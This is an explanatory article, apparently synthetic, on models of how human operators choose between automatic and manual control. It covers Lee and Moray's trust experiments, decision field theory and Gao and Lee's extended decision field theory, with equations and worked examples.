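# Extended decision field theory and cognitive-architecture models of reliance on automation

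## Choosing between automatic and manual control: the experiments of 1992 to 1994

People can switch many machines between manual and automatic control. A pilot can engage the autopilot, a driver can turn on cruise control, and a process plant operator can set a pump's speed by hand or let a controller set it. Models of reliance on automation describe, in equations or computer programs, how people make this choice and how they change it with experience. In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) derived one such model, extended decision field theory, from a general psychological theory of choice. Other models are programs written in ACT-R, a general simulation of human thought and action, or assume that people recall similar past episodes and choose what worked then.

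In the basic case, one operator repeatedly chooses whether to run one machine automatically or by hand. Each choice affects what the operator sees next. Someone who works by hand learns about their own skill but may learn little about how the automation would have done. People rely on automation both too much and too little. Overreliance, which human-factors researchers often call misuse, means leaving the automation in charge when it is not up to the task. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Underreliance, often called disuse, means turning down automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers.

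### Trust, self-confidence and reliance

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a machine or another person will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Self-confidence is the corresponding expectation about one's own manual control. Reliance is behaviour, meaning that the operator has the automation switched on or follows its advice. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Operators also sometimes rely on a machine they doubt because they have no better option.

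Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviewed studies that had measured both trust in automation and reliance on it. The average correlation was only .13, so trust accounted for less than 2% of the variation in reliance. Results varied widely, with a correlation of .71 in one 1996 experiment. Much of this literature concerns aids that are always present, so the average does not establish how closely trust and reliance are related when people can switch between automatic and manual control. It does make it unsafe to infer people's trust from their use of a machine.

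### Simple trust updating

The simplest way to model trust over time is to move it up after good performance and down after bad:

T(n) = T(n−1) + a[performance − T(n−1)]

Here T(n) is trust after episode n, performance is how well the automation did in that episode, and a is a learning rate between 0 and 1. After each episode, trust moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the performance just seen, which psychologists call a delta rule.

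Suppose 1 stands for perfect performance and 0 for complete failure, trust starts at 0.80, and the learning rate is 0.3. If the machine succeeds, trust rises to 0.80 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.86. If it then fails, trust falls to 0.86 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.86) = 0.60. A second success brings trust to 0.72, and a third brings it back to 0.80.

The failure lowered trust by 0.26, while the success before it had raised trust by only 0.06, although the learning rate was the same. This is because high trust is further from the value for a failure than from the value for a success. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, found a similar asymmetry in people. Their 75 participants each did 40 picture-recognition trials with advice from an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, and the aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did. The simple rule can account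 for that result, but two others are harder for it to explain. A failure by the aid lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong, and a success raised trust more when the participant's unaided answer had been wrong. The aid's performance was the same within each comparison, so the rule would give the same change from the same starting trust.

Under this rule, trust also lags behind performance, because it is a weighted average of all past performance. With a learning rate of 0.3, the latest episode has a weight of 0.30, the one before it 0.21, and the one before that about 0.15. A smaller learning rate gives older episodes a larger share of the weight and makes trust slower to change. Slow change in trust alone is therefore not evidence of anything more than simple updating.

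The rule does not specify how trust leads to action. At a trust of 0.60, one operator might switch the machine off at once and another might carry on until trust fell to 0.40. The rule also does not account for attention, since every episode counts in full whether or not the operator was watching. An episode's weight depends only on how long ago it happened, so the formula cannot represent an operator who thinks of a fault from last month because today's conditions look similar.

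### Trust at the pasteurisation plant, 1992

John Lee and Neville Moray ran the first experiments to quantify how people choose between automatic and manual control. Their participants ran a computer simulation of a pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, and could control each of the three automatically or manually. Gao and Lee describe a later version of the plant, in which the aim was to produce as much juice as possible without burning it or having to recycle it. Time lags and feedback loops made this harder.

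According to Yang and colleagues' summary, each participant in the 1992 experiment did 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after every trial. Pump faults appeared on trials 26 and 40. One fault lasted a single trial and the other lasted through all the trials of another day, according to Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*. Raeth and Reising (1998) give more detail in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that Lee and Moray both reviewed. Each trial took six minutes, and the participants were inexperienced. A faulty pump's rate differed from the operator's setting by an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35%, with random variation around that average.

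Trust rose gradually while the pumps worked and dropped sharply when one failed. Lee's (1992) dissertation on this work, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effects of both the temporary and the lasting fault spread over several trials. This was the first evidence of inertia of trust, the tendency of trust to lag behind changes in the machine.

Lee and Moray then fitted a time-series model, a statistical equation that predicts each rating from the rating before it and from other measurements on the present and previous trials. With the coefficients that Raeth and Reising give, and leaving out random error, it is:

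trust(t) = 0.570 trust(t−1) − 0.740 fault(t) + 0.296 fault(t−1) + 0.062 performance(t) − 0.013 performance(t−1)

Trust runs from 1 to 10. Performance is the combined output of the operator and plant, as a percentage of the best possible output. Fault is 0 when the pump works and 1 to 4 for the four sizes of fault.

If performance stays at 70 and nothing breaks, trust settles at about 8. The table follows it from there through a fault of the largest size, with performance held at 70 to keep the sum simple. (A real fault would usually lower output as well, and trust with it.)

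| Trial | Fault lasts one trial | Fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 4.1 |

Most of the loss of trust comes at once. After a single bad trial, most of the recovery is also quick, and only the last half point or so returns slowly. If the fault persists, trust falls further on each trial, towards a floor of about 3.8. Trust therefore has some inertia in these data, but not much.

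The inertia did not require a new mechanism either. The coefficient of 0.570 on previous trust means that 57% of the old value carries over, as it would in simple trust updating with a learning rate of 0.43. The fault terms do add something to simple updating. A fault lowered trust even when output held up, so participants were judging the pump itself as well as its output.

Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding measurements from two or three trials back did not improve the fit, and concluded that people in this situation use no more than "one back". That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the equation includes previous trust, which already contains a trace of every earlier trial. The result rules out only a separate, direct influence of older trials that is detectable in these data.

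Dekarske and colleagues point out that the instructions for the trust ratings asked participants to assess the plant's performance on four criteria: predictability, dependability, faith and trust. This wording may have tied the ratings more closely to performance than other wording would have.

### Trust minus self-confidence, 1994

Trust alone did not explain when operators changed mode. From the way participants had dealt with faults, Lee and Moray came to think that people compare their trust in the automatic controller with their confidence in doing the job by hand. In the next experiment participants rated both. The equation for use that came out of it, published in 1994, has this form:

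use(t) = φ use(t−1) + A₁[trust(t) − self-confidence(t)] + A₂ bias + random error

Use is the percentage of control the operator gives to the automation. Bias is the operator's lasting preference for automatic or manual control, and φ, A₁ and A₂ are weights.

The difference in the brackets partly explains why trust and reliance correlate so poorly. An operator who rates trust at 80 out of 100 and self-confidence at 90 has a difference of −10, which favours manual control. Another operator who rates them at 50 and 30 has a difference of +20 and should use the automation more, although someone looking only at trust would expect the opposite.

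Lee reports that the model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave the same pattern, and the biases estimated from people's use matched their general attitudes towards automation. The percentages are high partly because the model includes previous use. If operators seldom change mode, the last trial predicts the next one well whatever they think of the machine. Patton's findings therefore provide useful independent support for the difference between trust and self-confidence as a predictor. People used automation more as trust exceeded self-confidence, both in a warehouse-management task and in a task that involved identifying hostile ships. The equal weighting of trust and self-confidence is harder to defend, since, as Raeth and Reising observe, a point of one may not always exactly cancel a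 point of the other.

The term for previous use is the first evidence of inertia of reliance, as distinct from inertia of trust. In an invented example, φ and A₁ are both 0.5 and bias contributes a constant 30 points. An operator whose trust exceeds self-confidence by 30 points then settles at 90% automatic control. If the difference drops to −30 in a single trial and stays there, use falls to 60% on that trial, then to 45% and about 38%, and continues towards 30%, even though trust and self-confidence do not change after that first trial.

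Previous use could predict current use for several reasons. Switching may take effort, or the operator may want a clear advantage before giving up a mode that is working tolerably. Habit would produce the same pattern. The pattern would also appear if the ratings missed some slowly changing part of what the operator thinks of the machine, because previous use would then act as a proxy for that part in the equation. Experiments on repeated use published in the 2020s tried to distinguish such causes.

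### What the equations could not explain

Gao and Lee later described models of this type as primarily statistical: they fit the data without a psychological account of how the operator arrives at a decision. One problem with this arises when an equation is applied to a new task. The 0.570 in the trust equation applies to six-minute trials, and at that rate half the effect of an old trust level is gone after about seven and a half minutes. Raeth and Reising, who wanted to predict the trust of fighter pilots, kept the coefficients but ran the equation in steps of 12 seconds. With no other changes, half the effect would then be gone in 15 seconds. They replaced the values from the previous trial with moving averages over a longer period, weighted differently for experienced and inexperienced pilots. The original equation did not specify how long a pilot remembers a fault, or which faults, and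 they chose the weights from their reading of the literature, without pilot data.

The equation for use also leaves out the act of switching. It yields a percentage, such as 45% automatic control, but at any moment a controller is either on or off. An operator could reach 45% by switching once, about halfway through the trial, or by switching back and forth throughout. To distinguish these patterns, a model needs a switching threshold, a point that preference must pass before the person acts. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) still use the statistical form. They update trust with a first-order difference equation, in which each value depends on the one just before it, and add threshold conditions to produce the changes in reliance.

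The results already pointed to a role for attention, but the equations did not include it. In the last of the four experiments in his dissertation, Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. Patton, pooling later studies, likewise reports a correlation of −.31 between trust and monitoring. A trusting operator therefore has fewer chances to notice a small fault and may miss it. Yet the trust equation uses the size of the fault as an input, as if every operator had seen it.

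The choice of mode similarly affects what an operator can learn. Someone who switches a pump to manual control after a fault may be unable to see whether the automatic controller has recovered, and could stay with manual control long after it has. Lee and Moray's equations take faults, performance and ratings as given on each trial, whichever mode the operator is in. The 2006 model made the information the operator receives depend on the mode they have chosen.

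## Decision field theory, 1993: preference that builds up as attention shifts

Decision field theory describes how a person arrives at a decision, which Lee and Moray's equations did not. Busemeyer and Townsend (1993) presented it in *Decision Field Theory* as a general account of how people choose between actions with uncertain outcomes. In the theory, a person weighing two actions thinks of one possible outcome after another. Each thought shifts preference towards one action or the other, and the person acts once the preference for either is strong enough.

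Earlier theories of choice mostly left out time. Townsend and Busemeyer, in *Decision Making*, give the example of prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose between gambles. The theory multiplies the value of each outcome by a weight, adds up the results for each option and predicts that the person will choose the option with the larger total. A person with fixed weights and values would make the same choice every time, and the calculation doesn't give the time the choice would take. Busemeyer and Townsend started from a different problem, the conflict people feel about a goal that both attracts and repels them. *Survey of decision field theory* (Busemeyer and Diederich, 2002) traces the theory to a 1989 model of that conflict, which had no random element, and its name to the psychologist Kurt Lewin's "field theory" of personality.

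### Outcomes, attention and valence

Gao and Lee explain the theory with the example of an operator who must choose between automatic and manual control. A fault may affect either the automation or manual control. The payoffs are arbitrary, but automation brings the larger gain when it is the right choice and the larger loss when it is the wrong one.

| | Automation has a fault | Manual control has a fault |
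|---|---|---|
| Operator chooses automation | −500 | +500 |
| Operator chooses manual control | +200 | −200 |
| Advantage of automation | −700 | +700 |

Panchal's *Module 13 Decision Field Theory*, a set of lecture slides on the 1993 paper, uses the same payoffs for a choice between two medical treatments for a patient who may have either of two diseases.

At each moment the operator gives some attention to each event. The valence of an action is its value at that moment, with each payoff weighted by the attention on the event that would produce it:

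V_A(n) = W₁(n) × (−500) + W₂(n) × (+500)

V_M(n) = W₁(n) × (+200) + W₂(n) × (−200)

Here A is automation, M is manual control, and n counts the moments, or samples. W₁ is the attention on an automation fault and W₂ the attention on a manual fault. (The full theory replaces each payoff with its utility, meaning how much it matters to the person. In this example the two are equal.)

Suppose the operator thinks about only one event at a time, and about the automation fault in 40% of samples. Each of those samples moves preference by −700, towards manual control, and each of the other 60% moves it by +700, towards automation. The mean movement, which the theory calls d, is 0.6 × 700 − 0.4 × 700 = +140. Each sample moves preference five times as far as the mean, and an operator who acted on the first thought would choose manual control 40% of the time.

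The 40% is a share of attention, and it need not equal the probability of a fault. Busemeyer and Diederich treat each weight as the joint effect of an event's probability and the attribute's importance. An operator might think an automation fault unlikely and still dwell on it because the last one was alarming. If the share of attention on that fault rose from 40% to 60%, d would change from +140 to −140 and the operator would come to favour manual control, even though the machine and the payoffs had not changed.

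Simple trust updating has no counterpart to this. But "attention" in the theory means attention to outcomes the operator imagines. The theory does not cover whether the operator is watching the machine.

### Building up to a decision

Preference is the running total of these momentary differences:

P(n) = P(n−1) + [V_A(n) − V_M(n)]

The operator chooses automation when P reaches a threshold, +θ, and manual control when it reaches −θ. Busemeyer and Townsend (1992), in *Fundamental derivations from decision field theory*, describe the threshold as the strength of a tendency that opposes action. In their example, a person rests a finger on a centre button and moves to a left or right button only when preference overcomes that tendency.

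An operator with a threshold of 1,400 might think first of a manual fault, then of an automation fault, then twice more of a manual fault. Preference goes to 700, back to 0, to 700 again and then to 1,400, so the operator chooses automation after four samples. A second operator with the same threshold, payoffs and shares of attention might think of an automation fault twice at the start, reach −1,400 and choose manual control after two samples. The theory therefore predicts the probability of each choice, and two people who believe and want the same things can choose differently.

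In this example, the probability P of choosing automation is 1/[1 + (0.4/0.6)^k], where k is the number of consecutive samples favoring automation needed to move preference from zero to the threshold. The mean number of samples before a decision is (θ/d) × (2P − 1), where θ is the threshold and d is the mean change in preference per sample.

| Threshold | k | Probability of choosing automation | Mean number of samples |
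|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 1,400 | 2 | 0.69 | 3.8 |
| 2,100 | 3 | 0.77 | 8.1 |

A higher threshold makes choices slower and more consistent, because a few unrepresentative thoughts are less likely to determine the choice. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, where the accurate choice is the one with the higher average payoff. Raising the threshold has diminishing returns. Moving it from one sample to two adds nine percentage points to the probability of choosing automation and takes about three more samples, while moving it from two to three adds eight points and takes more than four. To choose automation 98% of the time, the operator would need a threshold of ten samples and would take 48 on average. Busemeyer and Diederich's calculation for a different choice shows the same pattern. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2.5 increased the probability of the favoured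 option from 0.58 to 0.69, while the mean decision time grew sixfold.

Sometimes a person cannot choose when to stop deliberating, for example when an alarm requires an immediate response. For these cases, Busemeyer and Diederich remove the threshold, and the person takes whichever option is ahead when time runs out. An operator who had to decide after exactly five samples would choose automation 68% of the time, slightly less often than one who used a threshold of 1,400 and needed 3.8 samples on average. Stopping at a threshold is more efficient because it ends easy deliberations early.

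### Starting bias and the order of thoughts

So far preference has started at zero, but the theory also allows a starting bias, z, which comes from past experience. Suppose an operator has worked by hand for years and starts at −700. With a threshold of 1,400, this operator chooses automation only 42% of the time, although thinking about the outcomes favours it on average. A threshold of 2,100 allows more time to think and raises the figure to 61%, so automation becomes the operator's usual choice. The theory assumes that time pressure lowers the threshold, so hurried people act more on their initial leaning. It uses this to explain experiments in which a deadline reversed people's preferences.

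Samples may also count differently depending on when they occur. The growth-decay rate, s, represents this:

P(n) = (1 − s) × P(n−1) + [V_A(n) − V_M(n)]

An operator might think first of a manual fault (+700) and then of an automation fault (−700). When s is 0, the two cancel. When s is 0.2, the first thought's contribution has faded to 560 by the time the second arrives, and preference ends at −140. This is a recency effect, in which later thoughts count for more. When s is −0.2, the first thought's contribution has grown to 840 and preference ends at +140, which is a primacy effect.

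A positive s also limits how far preference can build up. On average it levels off at d/s, which is 700 in the example with s at 0.2. It would now take three thoughts of a manual fault in a row to reach a threshold of 1,400, instead of two as before. With s at 0.5, even an endless run of these thoughts would never quite bring preference to the threshold, so the operator would not decide.

This equation closely resembles simple trust updating, but it uses outcomes the operator imagines before acting instead of observed performance. Preference can therefore change several times while the machine does nothing new.

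Two more parts complete the theory. The first is a time unit, h, which is how long a person thinks about one pair of outcomes before attention shifts. If h were half a second, the 8.1 samples in the table would take about four seconds. The second comes from early work on approach and avoidance. As preference moves towards an action, the action's consequences matter more, and possible losses gain weight faster than possible gains. An operator close to choosing automation would find the possible loss of 500 increasingly hard to ignore, and might draw back. If both options threaten losses, the person is pushed away from each in turn, and the choice takes longer than one between two attractive options. Gao and Lee left this second part out of their model.

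### Evidence from single choices

An experiment that predates the theory shows most clearly why a model of choice might need sampling. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Busemeyer (1985) had six psychology students choose repeatedly between a sure payoff and an uncertain one. The sure payoff was −3, 0 or +3 cents. The uncertain payoff averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 5 or 50 cents. The students had one, two or three seconds to answer, and lost 25 cents if they were late. Each attended 15 one-hour sessions, and Busemeyer treated the first two as practice.

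All six students chose the uncertain option more often when its payoffs were more spread out if the alternative was a sure gain, and less often if the alternative was a sure loss. If people gave each option a fixed value, the wider spread would have shifted their choices in the same direction in both cases. Sampling explains this result well. A few remembered payoffs are a fair guide to whether the average is better than the sure amount when payoffs vary by about 5 cents, but they are almost no guide when payoffs vary by about 50 cents, so choices move closer to an even split.

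More time made the students more accurate when the spread was narrow and less accurate when it was wide. The second result counts against a simpler sampling model, in which people recall a set number of past payoffs and compare their average with the sure amount. In that model, extra time lets people recall more payoffs, which can only improve accuracy. An accumulation model with a starting bias can produce the decline. Suppose a student starts halfway to the threshold for the better option, perhaps because a sure loss is initially unappealing, and then draws samples that favour neither side. The student chooses the better option 75% of the time. If more time leads the student to double the threshold, that falls to 62.5%, because the student draws more uninformative samples before choosing, which weakens the effect of the starting bias.

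The analysis covered only six students, but it included more than 4,000 choices from each, and all six showed the pattern. They had also learned the payoffs from experience, as operators do.

The 1993 paper used the theory to explain nine kinds of finding, including the effects of time pressure and of the order of information, the tendency to choose faster when one option is strongly preferred, and cases in which people choose one gamble but put a higher selling price on another. The range is impressive, but most of these explanations came after the fact. Panchal's slides present the theory in seven stages, each adding one parameter to account for one more phenomenon, so the theory ought to fit those phenomena.

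Busemeyer and Diederich answer this worry by arguing that the same parameter values must predict choices at every length of deliberation, so timing data can show the theory to be wrong. The 1992 derivations leave five parameters to estimate, as many as in Roger Ratcliff's 1978 diffusion model, a standard model of response times. The argument about timing is a reasonable defence where researchers record how long each choice takes, as some did in the 2020s when they modelled how people accept automated advice. It helps less with the early automation experiments, which mainly measured trust ratings and the percentage of time in automatic control.

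### One decision at a time

Busemeyer's experiment also differs from controlling a pasteurisation plant in ways that matter for the theory. After every choice, the computer showed the students what the uncertain option paid, whether or not they had chosen it. Their choices did not affect later payoffs, and they had done most of their learning before the sessions that Busemeyer analysed. The experiment therefore tested how people choose once they know roughly what to expect, whereas a plant operator has to learn this by making choices.

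The 1993 theory has no mechanism for learning from outcomes. Payoffs and average attention weights are inputs that stay the same whatever happens after the choice. If the operator in the example chose automation and it failed, the theory would give no reason for the next decision to differ. The modeller would have to change the weights or the starting bias by hand. An abstract in Homer's *John Homer Promotion Portfolio* describes a later version that includes learning. The reason given there is that theories derived from described gambles are occasionally completely wrong about choices people make from experience.

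The theory also does not account for the operator's current mode. In Busemeyer and Townsend's illustration, the person starts with a finger on a centre button and has chosen nothing until the finger moves. A pump has no such neutral position, so an operator who cannot decide stays in the current mode.

Gao and Lee attribute part of the gap to two meanings of "dynamic". Decision field theory is dynamic because it models how thought unfolds before a single decision, whereas running a plant is dynamic because decisions affect one another and the plant changes in the meantime. Gao and Lee knew of no earlier use of the theory for problems like running a plant.

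Gao and Lee chose decision field theory because preference in the theory behaves much as trust does. Both fluctuate, both start from a bias that differs between people, and both have inertia because they depend on their own earlier values. A difference in time scale weakens the comparison. Preference in Busemeyer's experiment had at most three seconds to build up, whereas trust in Lee and Moray's took several six-minute trials to settle after a fault. To apply the equations over the longer period, Gao and Lee replaced the imagined payoffs with beliefs about the automation and about manual control, which the operator revises with experience.

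## Extended decision field theory, 2006: how one control decision affects the next

Gao and Lee's extended decision field theory (EDFT) models the use of automation as a loop. The operator holds beliefs about how well the automation and manual control work. These beliefs shape trust and self-confidence, and the difference between the two determines the control mode. The mode then determines what the operator can observe, and so believe, at the next step. Gao and Lee took the order of the steps from a 1975 framework by Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions and intentions to behaviour. In EDFT, trust and self-confidence are the attitudes, preference is the intention and reliance is the behaviour.

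### From capability to belief

The modeller starts the loop by supplying two numbers, the automation's capability (C_A) and the operator's capability under manual control (C_M). Capability covers both how often faults occur and how well the task goes when there are none, although Gao and Lee calculated it from faults alone when they simulated an experiment. Both numbers are on the same scale, so the model can subtract one from the other. Gao and Lee concede that human-factors research has no standard measure of automation capability, and that a single number would be hard to estimate for a complex system.

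The operator does not know these numbers and has a belief, B, about each. How a belief changes depends on whether the operator can currently see how well that mode performs:

Performance visible: B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b1)[C(n−1) − B(n−1)]

Performance hidden: B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b0)[B(0) − B(n−1)]

The same pair of equations applies to the automation and to manual control. When performance is visible, belief moves towards the true capability. The parameter b1 represents the transparency of the display and is never below 1. At 1, belief matches the latest capability. At 2, belief covers half the remaining distance at each step, and at 10, a tenth. Gao and Lee chose 2 for operators who heard a continuous sound linked to the state of the plant, and 10 for operators who heard unrelated noise. At 100 or more, a simulated operator's belief barely responds to a gradual change.

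In this model, a poor display only delays accurate belief. However large b1 is, belief comes to match capability if capability stays constant for long enough. Modeling a display that permanently overstated the machine's performance would require a different equation.

When performance is hidden, belief moves back towards B(0), the operator's first impression, at a speed set by the parameter b0. When b0 is 1, belief returns to B(0) in a single step, and when b0 is 50, it takes 34 steps to get halfway back. If b0 is extremely large, the operator keeps the last belief formed while performance was visible.

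### From belief to trust and self-confidence

Trust, T, follows belief about the automation, and self-confidence, SC, follows belief about manual control:

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n−1) + s × B_A(n) + ε(n)

SC(n) = (1 − s) × SC(n−1) + s × B_M(n) + ε(n)

Here s is the growth-decay rate from decision field theory, and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². A small s means that trust and self-confidence have a lot of inertia. Gao and Lee use the same s for both to keep the model simple.

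The 1993 equation for preference added each new input at full strength, but these equations multiply it by s. In the earlier example with s at 0.2, preference would level off at the mean input of 140 instead of at 700. Gao and Lee preferred this form because they assumed that, given enough time, an operator's preference for a mode comes to match how much better that mode really is. Busemeyer and Townsend had already described this form in 1992 as a special case of their theory and called it the "proportional change growth model".

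Gao and Lee describe trust as an emotional response to the automation's capability, but nothing in the equation is specific to emotion. Trust differs from belief only by lagging behind it and fluctuating at random.

They took their value for s, 0.5, from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, where it described change from one trial to the next. A step in EDFT must be shorter than a trial, because simulated operators without a threshold switched back and forth within a single trial. The equations do not specify the length of a step, so s is as hard to apply to a new task as Lee and Moray's coefficients were. In Jeevanandam and Jain's driving model, where a step lasts one second, almost all of a driver's trust carries over to the next step.

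### Preference and the switching threshold

Preference for automation is the difference between the two attitudes:

P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

Putting the equations for trust and self-confidence into this one gives the rule by which preference changes:

P(n) = (1 − s) × P(n−1) + s × [B_A(n) − B_M(n)] + ε_P(n)

The noise in preference, ε_P, combines the noise in trust and in self-confidence, so its variance is 2σ².

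A point of trust therefore counts as much as a point of self-confidence, as it did in Lee and Moray's 1994 equation. Later evidence makes this doubtful. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people decide, across 7,200 trials in total, whether to accept a simulated AI system's output or act independently. The tasks were grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about images. Beliefs about the AI's accuracy influenced the decisions much more than self-confidence did. According to the abstract, self-confidence still reduced delegation when those beliefs were held constant, but according to the introduction, it no longer predicted delegation.

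EDFT also separates trust and self-confidence too sharply. Yang and colleagues argue that the two are probably not independent, because self-confidence is closely associated with ability. They found that an aid's success raises trust more when the person's own answer was wrong. EDFT cannot reproduce this finding, because trust in EDFT responds to the machine's capability in the same way whether or not the operator could have done the task alone.

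The operator's mode follows from preference and from the mode already in use:

- If P(n) is above +θ, the operator uses automatic control.
- If P(n) is below −θ, the operator uses manual control.
- Anywhere in between, the operator stays in the current mode.

This makes the outcome depend on the current mode, as it did not in the 1993 theory, because an undecided operator stays in that mode. Two operators with identical trust and self-confidence may be in different modes because they started in different ones. Jeevanandam and Jain's model also has thresholds, but its driver switches the automation on and off at the same level of trust, so there is no middle region in which the existing mode persists.

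The last parameter, z, is the starting bias. It equals T(0) − SC(0), and Gao and Lee also set it equal to the difference between the two initial beliefs.

| Parameter | What it represents | Value in Gao and Lee's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | How slowly belief follows visible performance | 2 with informative sound, 10 with unrelated noise |
| b0 | How slowly belief returns to the first impression when performance is hidden | 50 |
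| s | How quickly trust and self-confidence follow belief | 0.5 |
| σ² | Size of the random fluctuations | 0.1 with informative sound, 0.2 with unrelated noise |
| θ | How far preference must pass zero before the operator switches | 0.27 |
| z | Initial bias towards automation | 0.3 |

Only five of the six parameters are free, because Gao and Lee set the threshold at 1.9 times √(2σ²), the standard deviation of the noise in preference. Their figures do not quite agree. The formula gives a threshold of 0.85 if 0.1 is the variance, and 0.27 if 0.1 is the standard deviation, which is probably what they meant.

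### Back to information: two kinds of automation

The kind of automation determines what the operator can see next. Gao and Lee call automation mode-independent if its performance is visible whether or not the operator is using it. Their example is radar in air traffic control, where controllers can see how the radar is working even when they do not accept the information it provides. With mode-dependent automation, the operator can judge performance only by using it. For example, a person sorting pages by hand cannot see how well a photocopier would sort them.

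Manual control can also be either always visible or mode-dependent. In the pasteurisation experiment that Gao and Lee simulated, every trial began in automatic mode and the automation's capability stayed the same throughout. They therefore treated the automation as always visible. Operators could learn about manual control only by switching to it, so it was mode-dependent.

Systems that give advice can also be mode-independent. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a user makes a decision alone, sees an AI system's prediction, and then makes a final decision. Afterwards, the user finds out whether the prediction and the final decision were right, so someone who rejected the advice learns as much about its accuracy as someone who took it.

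Gao and Lee did not consider automation whose performance stays hidden even during use. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that people mostly consult language models about things they do not already know, which makes errors hard for them to notice. In one of its experiments, participants had no feedback between rounds. The EDFT equations can represent this as hidden performance in both modes, so that belief stays at the first impression however bad the advice is. The study also raised the possibility that an assistant might argue differently when it is wrong, which would help users detect its errors. In EDFT, such cues would make performance visible but hard to read, with a large b1.

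In EDFT, each control decision affects the next because the information the operator receives depends on whether the automation is on or off. Jeevanandam and Jain's much later model also has continuous trust and on-or-off reliance, but its equations for trust are the same in both modes, so the driver's choice has no effect on the driver's later trust. They name this as an assumption to relax in future work.

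### A fault, step by step

Suppose an operator is using automation with a capability of 1.0, and believes and trusts accordingly. Manual capability, the operator's belief about it and self-confidence are all 0.7, so self-confidence has no reason to change, whichever mode is in use. Preference starts at 0.3. The automation's capability then drops to 0.3 and stays there. With s at 0.5, b1 at 2, a threshold of 0.27 and no noise, the model gives these values:

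| Step | Belief about automation | Trust | Preference | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.300 | Automatic |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.825 | 0.125 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.650 | −0.050 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.388 | 0.519 | −0.181 | Automatic |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.431 | −0.269 | Automatic |
| 5 | 0.322 | 0.377 | −0.323 | Manual |

At step 1, belief covers half the distance from 1.0 to 0.3 and reaches 0.65. Trust then covers half the distance from 1.0 to 0.65. By step 2 the operator trusts the machine less than manual control and would switch if there were no threshold. With the threshold, the operator almost switches at step 4 and does switch at step 5. The delay until step 2 is inertia of trust, and the three further steps are inertia of reliance.

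The threshold can prevent a switch as well as delay it. Without noise, this operator gives up the automation only if trust falls below 0.43 and returns to it only if trust rises above 0.97. If the fault had lowered capability to 0.5, trust would have levelled off at 0.5 and the operator would have left the automation on indefinitely, although manual control was better by 0.2. An operator already working by hand would likewise never turn to automation with a capability of 0.9. A high threshold in EDFT protects the operator from switching because of a brief fluctuation, but it can also keep the operator in the worse mode.

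### Return after a repair

Suppose someone repairs the automation the moment the operator switches to manual control, restoring its capability to 1.0. If its performance is visible, belief rises from 0.322 to 0.661 and then to 0.830. Trust then rises too, and preference passes zero at step 3. The operator switches back to automation at step 7, when preference reaches 0.277.

If performance is hidden, the operator's belief changes in the same way, and at the same speed, whether or not the machine is repaired. It changes only by moving back towards the first impression, which was 1.0 in this example.

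| While the operator works by hand | Return if the machine is repaired | Return if the machine stays faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Performance visible | 7 steps | Never |
| Performance hidden, b0 = 1 | 5 steps | 5 steps |
| Performance hidden, b0 = 50 | 156 steps | 156 steps |
| Performance hidden, b0 very large | Only through noise | Only through noise |

With b0 at 1, an operator who cannot see the machine's performance after giving it up returns to it two steps sooner than one who can watch the repaired machine at work. This is because belief jumps straight to the first impression when performance is hidden, whereas watching the machine only halves the error in belief at each step. If the machine is still faulty, the operator who cannot see its performance will use it for five steps, give it up, forget the fault, and return five steps later. Without noise, this cycle repeats forever, and the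 operator spends half the time relying on a faulty machine.

Some real operators may behave like this. A person who gave up on a machine months ago may try it again because it was good before, or because the memory of the fault has faded. But the equation poorly describes someone who switches the machine on to find out whether it has been fixed. The operator in EDFT never tries the automation to gain information, because the preference equation gives no value to learning, even though using the machine is the only way to learn in the mode-dependent case.

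The operator's first impression also has a lasting effect. The starting preference fades, by half at each step when s is 0.5, but the initial belief stays in the model permanently as the point to which the operator's opinion returns whenever performance is hidden. In the example without noise, the initial belief has to be above 0.97 for the operator to return to the automation after the fault. An operator with an initial belief of 0.9 would never return, whatever the value of b0 and however well the repair went. Gao and Lee found in simulations that the starting bias had most of its effect in this indirect way.

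When b0 is very large, belief stays at 0.322 and preference settles at about −0.38, so noise would have to raise preference by 0.65 to reach the threshold. If the standard deviation of the noise in trust and in self-confidence is 0.1, preference will be above the threshold on about one step in 28,000. If 0.1 is the variance, as printed, it will be above the threshold on about one step in 10. In that case, an operator who distrusts a hidden machine would soon use it again by accident, so the slip over the noise parameter greatly changes this prediction.

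Gao and Lee suggested that the two kinds of automation might explain why trust and reliance recovered quickly after faults in some experiments and slowly in others. In the example, the same fault and repair lead to anything from a return within 7 steps to practically no return.

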